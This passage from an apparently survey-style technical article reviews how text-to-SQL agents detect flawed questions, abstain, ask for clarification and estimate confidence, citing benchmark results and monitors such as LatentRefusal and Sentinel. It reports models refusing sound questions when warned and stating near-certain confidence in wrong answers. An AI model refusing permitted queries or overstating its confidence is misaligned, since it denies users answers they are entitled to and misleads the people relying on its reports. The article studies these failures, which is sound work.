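With the ordinary prompt, the average model detected one in three flaws, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, detected just under half. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 28.1%, and GPT-5.4 detected 26.1%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-6.1-Sol. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 24.7%, compared with 42.2% for the older DeepSeek V3.2.

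Detecting a flaw did not always stop a model from answering. On a scale where a full refusal counts as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, the average score under the ordinary prompt was 0.177. One test question was how many serious allergies a named patient had, but the database lists allergies without their severity. GPT-5.4 noted that there was no severity field and then counted all the patient's allergies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not detect a problem and searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe". ChatGLM-5.1 declined, explaining that the question could not be answered from the table. GPT-5.4's note would help a doctor who read it, but an interface that displays only the number would hide it.

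When warned, the models caught some flaws far more often than others. They caught 97.2% of self-contradictory questions and 92.3% of those that asked for something the schema plainly lacked. They also caught 90.0% of tasks beyond SQL and 86.1% of questions needing outside knowledge. Detection fell to 75.7% for undefined terms, 61.1% for missing conditions and 58.6% for questions where the team had hidden part of the schema. It was lowest for ambiguous questions, at 24.2%, and for those that left the operation unclear, at 19.3%. So a warned agent would probably catch the request for a potassium result both below 3.5 and above 6.0, but would usually pick a date column for "from March" without mentioning the ambiguity.

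Agents usually fail by choosing one interpretation of a question without saying so. Lin and colleagues analysed 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% the model had added something the question did not support, such as a threshold, a definition or a choice of column.

### Warnings and unneeded refusals

A warning in the prompt is easy to add, and on average it doubled the number of flaws that models detected, but it also made them refuse sound questions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected the most flaws when warned, but it wrote no query for more than half of the sound questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected fewer but answered nearly every sound question, which makes it far more useful as an agent.

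DeepSeek would have the better result if only flawed questions were scored. The third prompt, which tells the model that the question is flawed, shows why that would be misleading. A model can score well on flawed questions simply by agreeing, but on a sound question it has to use the schema to contradict its instructions. Qwen3.5-397B refused almost every question, flawed or sound, so its detection score of 96.8% is not evidence of good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 93% of the flawed questions and 6% of the sound ones, so it was distinguishing between them. Even so, it declared only 70.4% of the sound questions valid. For at least 23% of them, it accepted the false claim that the question was flawed but still wrote the query.

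The false instruction tests whether a model acts on a false claim in its prompt. The results can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would refuse sound questions, since no operator would tell an agent that every question is flawed. The warning is closer to a prompt an operator might use, and with it, models unnecessarily refused an average of 9.7% of the time.

That rate matters because most real questions are probably sound. Suppose staff ask 100 questions and 10 of them are flawed. With the warning, an agent with average scores would decline about six of the flawed questions and about nine of the 90 sound ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. With the ordinary prompt, it would decline about two flawed questions and one sound one.

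Refusing a sound question might be acceptable if the agent would have got it wrong anyway. Lin and colleagues checked this by running the models' queries for 1,726 of the sound questions. Under the ordinary prompt, the models wrote a query for 98.7% of the questions, and 72.2% of those queries were correct. The warning cut the share of questions with a query to 90.2% but left accuracy at 72.2%, so the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Telling the models that every question was flawed cut the share to 52.4% and raised accuracy only to 76.2%.

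A refusal can sound reasonable and still be wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 declined to find the most common first name because the table held only full names, although SQL can split a name at the first space. A hospital agent would make the same mistake if it declined to count patients over 65 because the table has birth_date but no age. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to look up when Roma hosted the Olympic Games because Roma was not among the rows it could see. An agent that can run queries could have checked the table for Roma, but Lin and colleagues allowed each model only one reply, so their rates may not carry over to agents.

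RS(c) alone does not show how often an agent refuses needlessly, so developers should publish both the share of sound questions their agent refuses and the share of flawed questions it catches. An agent can easily improve the first figure by refusing fewer questions overall, or the second by refusing more.

### Whether reasoning training helps

Many current models learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of how this training affects abstention, compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. It used 20 sets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and similar problems. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting the models reason for longer usually improved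 their accuracy but either left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not report this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause, because it favours definite answers. In one openly documented model series, abstention fell after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

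The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of its tests uses a database. Later evidence for small and medium-sized models is similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions still had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than the ordinary versions. They identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning afterward.

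Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalised reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar database. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better with unanswerable questions. After training to handle such questions, a model of only 3 billion parameters became competitive with much larger ones.

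Rewarding a model for declining can make it decline too often. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate score for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". If a fallback earns 0.8, a model should attempt a problem only if its chance of success is at least 0.8, which is Chow's rule with a penalty of 4. Under standard training methods, however, some models learned to fall back every time. Once a model almost never attempts the task, it succeeds too rarely for training to reverse the behaviour.

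The team changed the training objective so that this pull does not fade. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9%, and lowered the share answered correctly by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the original model attempted every problem, about a third of the answers the cautious model gave were still wrong. These problems all have solutions, so the model was learning the limits of its own ability. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a table lacks a column, which is a different skill.

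Training that rewards only correct answers makes models less likely to abstain, but a different reward can reverse this, so reasoning itself does not seem to be harmful. It is unclear whether the largest current models still have this problem, because nobody outside the companies that build them can compare them with versions that lack the reasoning training. In *PremiseSQL*, newer models are not always better than older ones at detecting flaws, and no model detects even half of them without a warning.

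### Detecting the problem before writing a query

If a model's internal state indicates that a question has no answer, software might read that signal directly instead of waiting for the model to output a refusal. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-to-SQL. Song and colleagues' hospital agent also checks answerability first, but LatentRefusal does so before the model generates any text.

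A language model turns each piece of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list at each layer. LatentRefusal uses these hidden states.

1. The software gives the schema and the question to an open model, such as Qwen-3-8B.
2. It copies the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the model.
3. A small separate network, the probe, reads them. Most of the prompt is schema text, while the sign of trouble may be a single word such as "allergic", so the probe contains gates that learn to turn down the irrelevant parts.
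4. The probe averages what is left and outputs a probability that the question is answerable.
5. If the probability is below a threshold, the software returns a refusal. Otherwise the model writes its query.

Training changes only the probe, which has 19 million parameters. Training requires about 300 questions labelled answerable or unanswerable and takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The operator then uses further labelled questions to set the threshold. In use, the probe adds about 2 milliseconds.

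Ren and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that needed a flag) and recall (the share of questions needing a flag that got one). The probe averaged 88.8% over four test sets with Qwen-3-8B and 88.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting the larger DeepSeek-Chat to judge answerability gave 83.2%. Refusing every question would give an F1 of 66.7% on a test set that is half unanswerable. The probe scored highest, at about 99%, on a private set of Chinese business questions, so outsiders cannot reproduce that result. It scored about 80% on AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous questions, where the prompted model reached 70.3%.

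On medical questions from the TriageSQL dataset, the probe had a recall of 99.8% but a precision of 77.2%. If these figures describe refusals, as the paper's wording suggests, nearly a quarter of its refusals were unnecessary, and the published accuracy of 85.0% implies that it refused about 30% of the answerable questions. Loosening the threshold would reduce these refusals, but the probe would then miss more unanswerable questions.

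The method needs the hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. It therefore suits an organisation that runs an open model on its own machines, as a hospital might for privacy. An operator could place a small open model with a probe in front of a stronger closed one, but the check would depend on the small model's understanding of the schema. Ren and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The probe also needs retraining for each new field. It sometimes misses columns with similar meanings, such as revenue and gross profit, and questions that need long chains of joins.

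Some systems avoid the problem by design, by letting the model choose only among calculations that experts have defined in advance.

### When to ask instead of refuse

When the user could supply the missing information, an agent should ask for it. A doctor querying patient records, for example, can clarify which day "that day" was, whether "from March" refers to the sample or the report, and what counts as a serious result. But if the database has no allergy column, clarification won't make a question about allergies answerable, so the agent should decline and say why. If a question is contradictory, the agent should usually point out the conflict, since the user may have mistyped a number.

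Asking also has a cost, so it isn't always worthwhile. Under RS(c), guessing is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, where p is now the probability that the agent's best guess at the meaning is right. If asking leads to the right answer but costs the user k points in time and patience, it is worth 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

k < (1 + c)(1 − p).

When p = 0.9 and c = 1, a question is worth asking only if the burden of asking it is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer. Raising c to 9 raises that limit to the full value of the answer.

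To apply this, the agent has to know whether its doubt comes from the question or from its own work. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) separates the two for questions about medical records at the drug company Bayer. One example is "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", where "over 18" could refer to the patient's age now or at diagnosis.

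Their system writes three readings of the question, then three queries for each reading, and runs all nine. A language model judges how similar the readings are to each other and how similar the answers are. The ambiguity score measures how far the readings differ. The instability score measures how much the answers still vary after accounting for those differences. The March potassium question would be ambiguous if one reading used taken_on and another used reported_on. The answers would be unstable if two queries for the same reading returned 5 and 3 because one counted tests and the other counted patients. The user can resolve the ambiguity, but resolving the instability takes someone who can check the queries.

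Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested this with 109 questions, five models and four set-ups, which gave 2,180 answers, 95 of them wrong. They split each score at its median:

| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested action | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask the user | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the queries | 3.8% |
| High | High | Both | 8.9% |

The last group, where both scores were high, held a quarter of the answers and 51% of the errors. A reviewer who checked only that group would find half the errors, but would read about ten right answers for every wrong one. Splitting at the median also labels half of all questions ambiguous, however clear they are, so an operator would need a higher threshold to avoid constantly interrupting users. No users took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether asking them would have fixed the errors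 on ambiguous questions.

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi worry that repeated clarifying questions tire users, so their system can also pick the most plausible reading of a question, write it out in full and let the user edit it before any query runs. The dermatitis question becomes a count of unique patients whose first diagnosis came after a certain age. This takes less effort than answering several questions, but it only works if the user reads the rewritten version.

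### What clarifying questions do to users

Asking users questions may also make them check the answer less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement, such as a lock with a two-week delivery time when it had to be installed within a week.

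| | No questions asked | Two questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, though they did not report trusting the assistant more in general. They also accepted more recommendations, and some of that increase is a benefit because the recommendations followed their stated preferences. But they accepted more faulty recommendations too, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of these, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

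The experiment fixed the number of faulty recommendations in advance, so it cannot show how many errors clarifying questions prevent. If the same acceptance rates held for a data agent, asking clarifying questions would have to remove about a quarter of the wrong answers to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. It could easily remove more than that when the user's request is ambiguous, but it would remove almost none when the request is clear, and users would still check the answers less.

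The problem may also be harder with data agents. Participants could find each fault by comparing the recommendation with a short list of requirements on the same screen, but a doctor looking at a count of 5 has nothing to compare it with. A doctor who has just told the agent to use the date the sample was taken may also feel that the agent has understood the question, and be less likely to wonder whether it counted tests or patients.

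## How confidence in a single answer is estimated

Under Chow's rule, the software around an agent should show an answer when the probability that it is right is at least c / (1 + c). Neither the query nor its result includes that probability, so the software has to estimate it. It can ask the model to rate its own answer, read the probabilities the model assigned while writing the query, or repeat the question and check whether the answers match.

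### Calibration and ranking

Suppose agent C answers five questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets three right. Its accuracy is 60%, so its confidence is 30 points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap over many answers. It sorts them into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

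ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. All five of C's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C's three right answers contribute 0.01 each and its two wrong answers contribute 0.81 each, so its score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

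AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. C's six pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Agent D also gets three of five right with an average confidence of 90%, but its stated confidence is 96% for the right answers and 81% for the wrong ones.

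| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Agent C, with 90% rescaled to 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Agent D | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Agent D, with 96% and 81% rescaled to about 100% and 0% | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

Rescaling fixes the calibration of both agents but makes only D useful. With a penalty of 4 points per error, the threshold for answering is 0.8, so before rescaling both agents answer all five questions and score 3 − 8 = −5. After rescaling, C declines all five and scores 0 (assuming they were answerable), while D answers only the three it gets right and scores 3.

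The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, w₀ and w₁, to past answers that somebody has checked:

new confidence = σ(w₀ + w₁ × ln(p / (1 − p)))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result back into a probability. With w₁ = 1 and w₀ = −1.79, 90% becomes 60%, 95% becomes 76% and 99% becomes 94%. As long as w₁ is positive, this rescaling preserves the ranking of the values, so the AUROC cannot change. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own queries on Spider. ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.044, and AUROC stayed at 0.71.

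A low ECE is weak evidence that confidence is useful, because an agent can get an ECE of zero by reporting its average accuracy for every answer. The Brier score penalises this, but it also depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports its average accuracy a gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.07 if it is right 92.6% of the time. This makes Brier scores hard to compare between agents with different accuracy.

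### Asking the model

The simplest signal is verbalised confidence, where the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. This takes one call and works with any model. On the potassium question, the agent might reply "5" with a confidence of 95. The score can stay high when the model makes an error it does not detect, such as counting tests instead of patients.

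In a second method, known as P(True), the model first answers 5. The software then asks in a new turn whether 5 is correct and uses the model's probability for "yes" as the confidence. This takes two calls and gives the model another chance to detect the counting mistake, but without any new information.

### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes a query in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can average these probabilities over the whole query or find the token where the prediction was least certain. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) mostly take the second approach. They compute the entropy of the probabilities at each token, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and use the highest value as the query's uncertainty.

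In the potassium query, the token that matters is the one after `COUNT(`. If the model gives `*` a probability of 0.55 and `DISTINCT` 0.45, the entropy there is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum for two options. If it gives `*` 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 bits and the wrong query looks safe. Entropy can also be high when the answer is not in doubt, because SQL usually offers several correct ways to write a query and the model may split its probability between them.

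Somov and Tutubalina tested this on three models that are now old: T5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. For GPT-4 they used the average token probability because its full probabilities were not available. On a hospital dataset similar to the training data, their filter caught 92% of the largest T5 model's errors but lowered the share of questions that got a correct query from 71% to 63%. On databases the model had not seen in training, the filter caught 82% of errors but lowered that share from 71% to 27%. The filters were better at catching queries written for unanswerable questions than wrong queries for answerable ones, such as those with a counting mistake.

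Many operators cannot use token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Self-consistency estimates confidence from the answers alone. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the replies can differ, and runs each resulting query. The most common result becomes the answer, and the share of samples that returned it becomes the confidence. If five samples return 3, 3, 5, 3 and 5, the answer is 3 with a confidence of 0.6.

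Self-consistency tends to work because a query can be wrong in many ways. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains that mistaken queries tend to scatter across different results, while correct ones converge on the same result. But self-consistency fails when every sample makes the same mistake. If all five sampled queries count tests instead of patients, they all return 5, and the agent reports a wrong answer with full confidence.

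Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative case based on ones they have met in practice. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first letters of the site identifier. Sampling more answers to the question would probably return 2 again, since nothing in the schema suggests that the identifier contains the state.

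The software also has to define what counts as the same answer, because queries with different meanings can return the same result. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a stricter system that samples 50 queries per question and groups them by whether they return the same results on a set of database instances. The choice of correctness labels can make agreement scores look better than they are, as a later section explains.

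Semantic entropy uses the same samples but takes account of how the minority answers are spread. It groups answers with the same meaning, computes the entropy H of the group sizes and converts it to a confidence:

confidence = 1 − H / log₂ N

where N is the number of samples. For 3, 3, 5, 3, 5, the groups hold 60% and 40% of the samples, H is 0.97 and the confidence is 0.58. For 3, 3, 3, 5, 8, self-consistency is still 0.6, but semantic entropy gives 0.41 because the model produced three different answers.

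Entropy-based confidence does not depend on which answer the user sees. If four samples return the answer 3 and one returns 5, the confidence is 0.69 even if the software displays 5. Venkat and Anjali point out this flaw but find that it rarely matters, since replacing entropy with the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

### Agreement across table formats

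Repeated sampling varies the model's output. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, proposes varying the input instead. The same table can be written in several standard notations without losing any information. The first row of the potassium table looks like this in CSV and in JSON:

```text
101,potassium,6.4,mmol/L,2026-03-03

{"patient_id": 101, "test_name": "potassium", "value": 6.4,
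 "unit": "mmol/L", "taken_on": "2026-03-03"}
```

In Voss's method, multi-format agreement, the model answers the same question four times with randomness switched off, once each with the table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV. If the answers are 3, 3, 5 and 3, the confidence is 0.75. The reasoning is that a model that understands the table should give the same answer in every format. More than 85% of answers were right when all four formats agreed, compared with fewer than 40% when fewer than three agreed.

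The method assumes that the model reads the whole table in its prompt, as the models in Voss's study did. A hospital's laboratory table is far too long for that, so a data agent queries it with SQL. The agent could vary the format of the schema or the returned rows, but Voss did not test either.

### How the signals compare on tables

Voss compared five models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a set built on Wikipedia tables. The last column shows the AUROC of format agreement, which was measured on only 500 questions for GPT-4o.

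| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Every model was 23 to 30 points too confident. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its stated confidence was nearly useless, since it reported near-certainty whether it was right or wrong. Format agreement cut ECE from between 0.23 and 0.30 to between 0.09 and 0.17. (Voss's headline figures use a smoothed version of ECE that reaches 0.64. That is hard to reconcile with gaps of at most 30 points, so the ordinary ten-bin values are a safer guide.)

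Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model whose stated confidence ranked answers better than format agreement did, probably because it used more of the scale and lowered its confidence much further when it was wrong. Asking it afterwards whether its answer was correct removed that advantage, with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance.

TableBench has harder questions, and no model got more than 43% of them right. Voss ran 836 of them:

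| AUROC on TableBench | Stated confidence | P(True) | Format agreement | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 | not run | not run |
| Calls per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For these four models, self-assessment scored between 0.42 and 0.76, and the agreement methods scored between 0.78 and 0.86. GPT-4o, which Voss tested only on self-assessment, scored 0.77 with P(True). Gemini's P(True) score of 0.42 was worse than guessing, so its wrong answers tended to get higher ratings than its right ones. For GPT-4o mini, the difference between format agreement and stated confidence was small enough that it could be due to chance.

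Voss says format agreement matches repeated sampling with four calls instead of five. This holds for Llama on WikiTableQuestions, where all three agreement methods had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75. On TableBench, format agreement scored lower than repeated sampling for all three models that ran both. Taking the majority of five samples also raised Llama's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 69% to 80%, while voting across formats raised it by less than one percentage point. The fifth call therefore seems worth making. An operator who can make nine calls could use both methods, since combining them raised Llama's AUROC on WikiTableQuestions to 0.81, from 0.74 for repeated sampling alone.

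### Recalibrating with more information

Platt scaling cannot improve a ranking because its only input is the confidence value. Voss added facts about the task to the formula, including the number of rows and columns, the column types, the length of the question and whether the question contains words that signal a calculation. A lookup in a five-row table and a sum over 500 rows can then get different confidence values, even if both answers started at 99%.

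| Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.315 | 0.52 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.029 | 0.52 |
| With table and question features | 0.031 | 0.62 |

Table size and question complexity accounted for most of the gain. The method needs no extra model calls, but Voss fitted it on 1,000 questions with known answers. Its AUROC is still well below the 0.74 that format agreement reached. The method also measures the difficulty of the question more than the correctness of the particular answer, so a count over a large laboratory table would get a lower confidence whether the agent returned 3 or 5.

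Liu and colleagues add information from the queries. They sample 20 queries for a question, split each into clauses such as SELECT, FROM and WHERE, and count how often each clause of the chosen query appears among the 20. On the potassium question, all 20 might use the same table and conditions, while only 12 contain `SELECT COUNT(*)`. Comparing whole queries would not show where they differ. They then fit an extended version of Platt scaling to past questions to determine how much weight to give each clause.

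With Llama 3.1 70B on BIRD, this lowered ECE from 0.055 with ordinary Platt scaling to 0.031 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.72. The gain is modest given that the method needs 20 samples per question, although an operator can draw them in parallel.

Recalibration depends on the past questions resembling the new ones. Somov and Tutubalina found that their models stayed poorly calibrated on unfamiliar databases and query types even after rescaling. A hospital that changes its schema will probably need to check a new batch of answers and refit the formula.

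### Evidence from text-to-SQL

Agreement among samples predicts correctness less well when the model has to write SQL. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested several signals on 800 BIRD questions that GPT-4o mini answered with 45% accuracy. Agreement among eight samples reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, depending on whether the comparison used the queries' results, structure or text. Average token probability reached 0.67. Whether a query ran and returned rows scored 0.50, no better than chance, as one would expect if most wrong queries still run and return rows.

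Agreement between samples was the least reliable sign of correctness on the simpler queries, where the samples were often unanimous and wrong. Richardson got better results by asking a model to judge whether the query was correct, given the question and the schema. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.77 and 0.78 as judges. They made different mistakes, and combining them raised the score to 0.82, with an ECE of 0.03. A judge can detect that a query counts rows when the question asks about patients, an error that agreement misses if every sample makes it.

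The judge probably needs to be at least as capable as the model it checks. When GPT-4o mini reviewed and revised its own queries, it stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, and 47% were right.

Venkat and Anjali ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, taking five samples per question. They work for the company that makes the system they tested, but they report several results unfavourable to it. The company's score, which combined agreement between samples and a checklist of other faults, reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on Spider, while agreement alone reached 0.75. The checklist often penalised correct answers for unsupported remarks in the accompanying commentary.

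| AUROC for GPT-5.1's answers | BIRD, first run | BIRD, second run | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 judging its own answer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The judge in the second row receives the question, the queries, the rows they returned and the written answer, then gives a probability. Overall, it did about as well as agreement, a better result for self-assessment than in Voss's study. Part of this result may be an artefact, because another OpenAI model decided which answers were right. When Venkat and Anjali used execution accuracy instead, the judge did worse than agreement in all three tests, and averaging the two improved on agreement alone by only 0.01 to 0.03.

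Using an answer from another company's model gave a more robust improvement. Venkat and Anjali asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 each Spider question once and used its answer to break ties between questions with the same level of agreement. This raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80, and a smaller gain remained when execution accuracy was used to judge correctness.

Even the stronger model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 gave 73 wrong answers on Spider, and in 40 of them at least four of the five samples agreed. Showing only answers on which at least four samples agree would therefore include more than half of the errors. Right answers far outnumber these errors, so 95.5% of the answers shown would be correct, compared with 92.6% without the filter.

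Drawing five samples also takes about five times as much computation as drawing one. Each sample is an agent that looks up tables and runs queries, so an average question on BIRD took 23 model calls and about 171,000 input tokens. Comparing results also requires a safe environment for running the queries, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). The next section covers signals from an agent's trajectory, which may take less computation to obtain.

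### Newer models

The models in Voss's study are one to two years old, and later tests suggest that stated confidence has become more informative in some models but not in others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

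Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models as agents that search financial documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, which it nearly always did, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range. With only the relevant documents available, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. With irrelevant documents mixed in, its confidence averaged 93.5% and it was right 88.9% of the time. The test has only 41 questions, each asked three times, and the results depend partly on how strictly the grader matches answers.

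A model can be overconfident and still rank its chances of success fairly well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open mathematical conjectures, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71. Rescaling the forecasts of such a model could in principle correct its overconfidence.

Prompts can also help more than they used to. Hsiao had models judge the quality of texts, warned them that they had been overconfident in the past, and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this prompt cut calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models kept their accuracy under it, while older ones lost some. On recent GPT models, stated confidence also stayed more reliable than token probabilities when the judgement was more subjective.

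None of these four studies uses database questions, so they do not overturn Voss's finding that agreement works better on tables. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* still lists stated confidence, alongside agreement and token probabilities, as a standard option for text-to-SQL, and stated confidence is by far the easiest to try. But calibration differs so much between models of the same generation that an operator cannot infer it from a model's age or accuracy. A hospital would have to check a few hundred of the agent's answers on its own database, and check again when it changes the model.

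## Confidence and stopping across an agent's steps

A confidence value for a finished answer is available only after the agent has done the work. But a data agent also builds up a trajectory as it works on a question, which is the full record of its reasoning, queries and results. Software can read this record during the run and stop the agent if it seems likely to fail.

### What several steps change

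Early mistakes carry forward into an agent's later steps. Suppose the hospital agent decides at its first step to select March potassium tests by reported_on instead of taken_on. Every later query uses the same date column and runs without an error, so by the last step there is little sign of the mistake to lower the model's confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early wrong choice of tool can leave an agent highly confident in a completely incorrect result.

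One might ask the model for its confidence at each step and multiply the values. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin toss to show why this can fail even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an answer needs the right table and the right filter, and the agent gets each of them right half the time. Multiplying gives a quarter. But if both depend on whether the agent understood the question, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is a half. If the filter is right only when the table is wrong, the true chance is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

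P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two success rates of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.855, while multiplying the rates gives 0.81. Early mistakes that spoil later steps make the correlation positive, so multiplying tends to underestimate how often long runs succeed. The formula also assumes that every step has to succeed, but agents often repair a failed step, as the hospital agent did when it corrected the spelling of 'Potassium'. Estimating the outcome of the whole run directly is therefore safer.

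The model's stated confidence is a weak basis for that estimate. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The database provides evidence from outside the model, because an error message, an empty result or a reference to a missing column appears in the trajectory however confident the model sounds. A separate program can learn from past runs which of these patterns tend to precede wrong answers.

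Each step also requires a model call and usually a query. In the hospital study by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o took an average of 3.35 steps when it made up an answer to an unanswerable question and 2.12 when it correctly declined. One question was about a patient's prescriptions "in another department", which the schema does not record. The agent searched admissions, procedures and diagnoses for seven steps before it declined, although it could have declined at the start.

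### How Sentinel works

Song and colleagues built Sentinel, a monitor for this kind of agent. It leaves the agent unchanged and runs two small text classifiers on the trajectory. One estimates whether the question is answerable, and the other whether the run will end in a correct answer.

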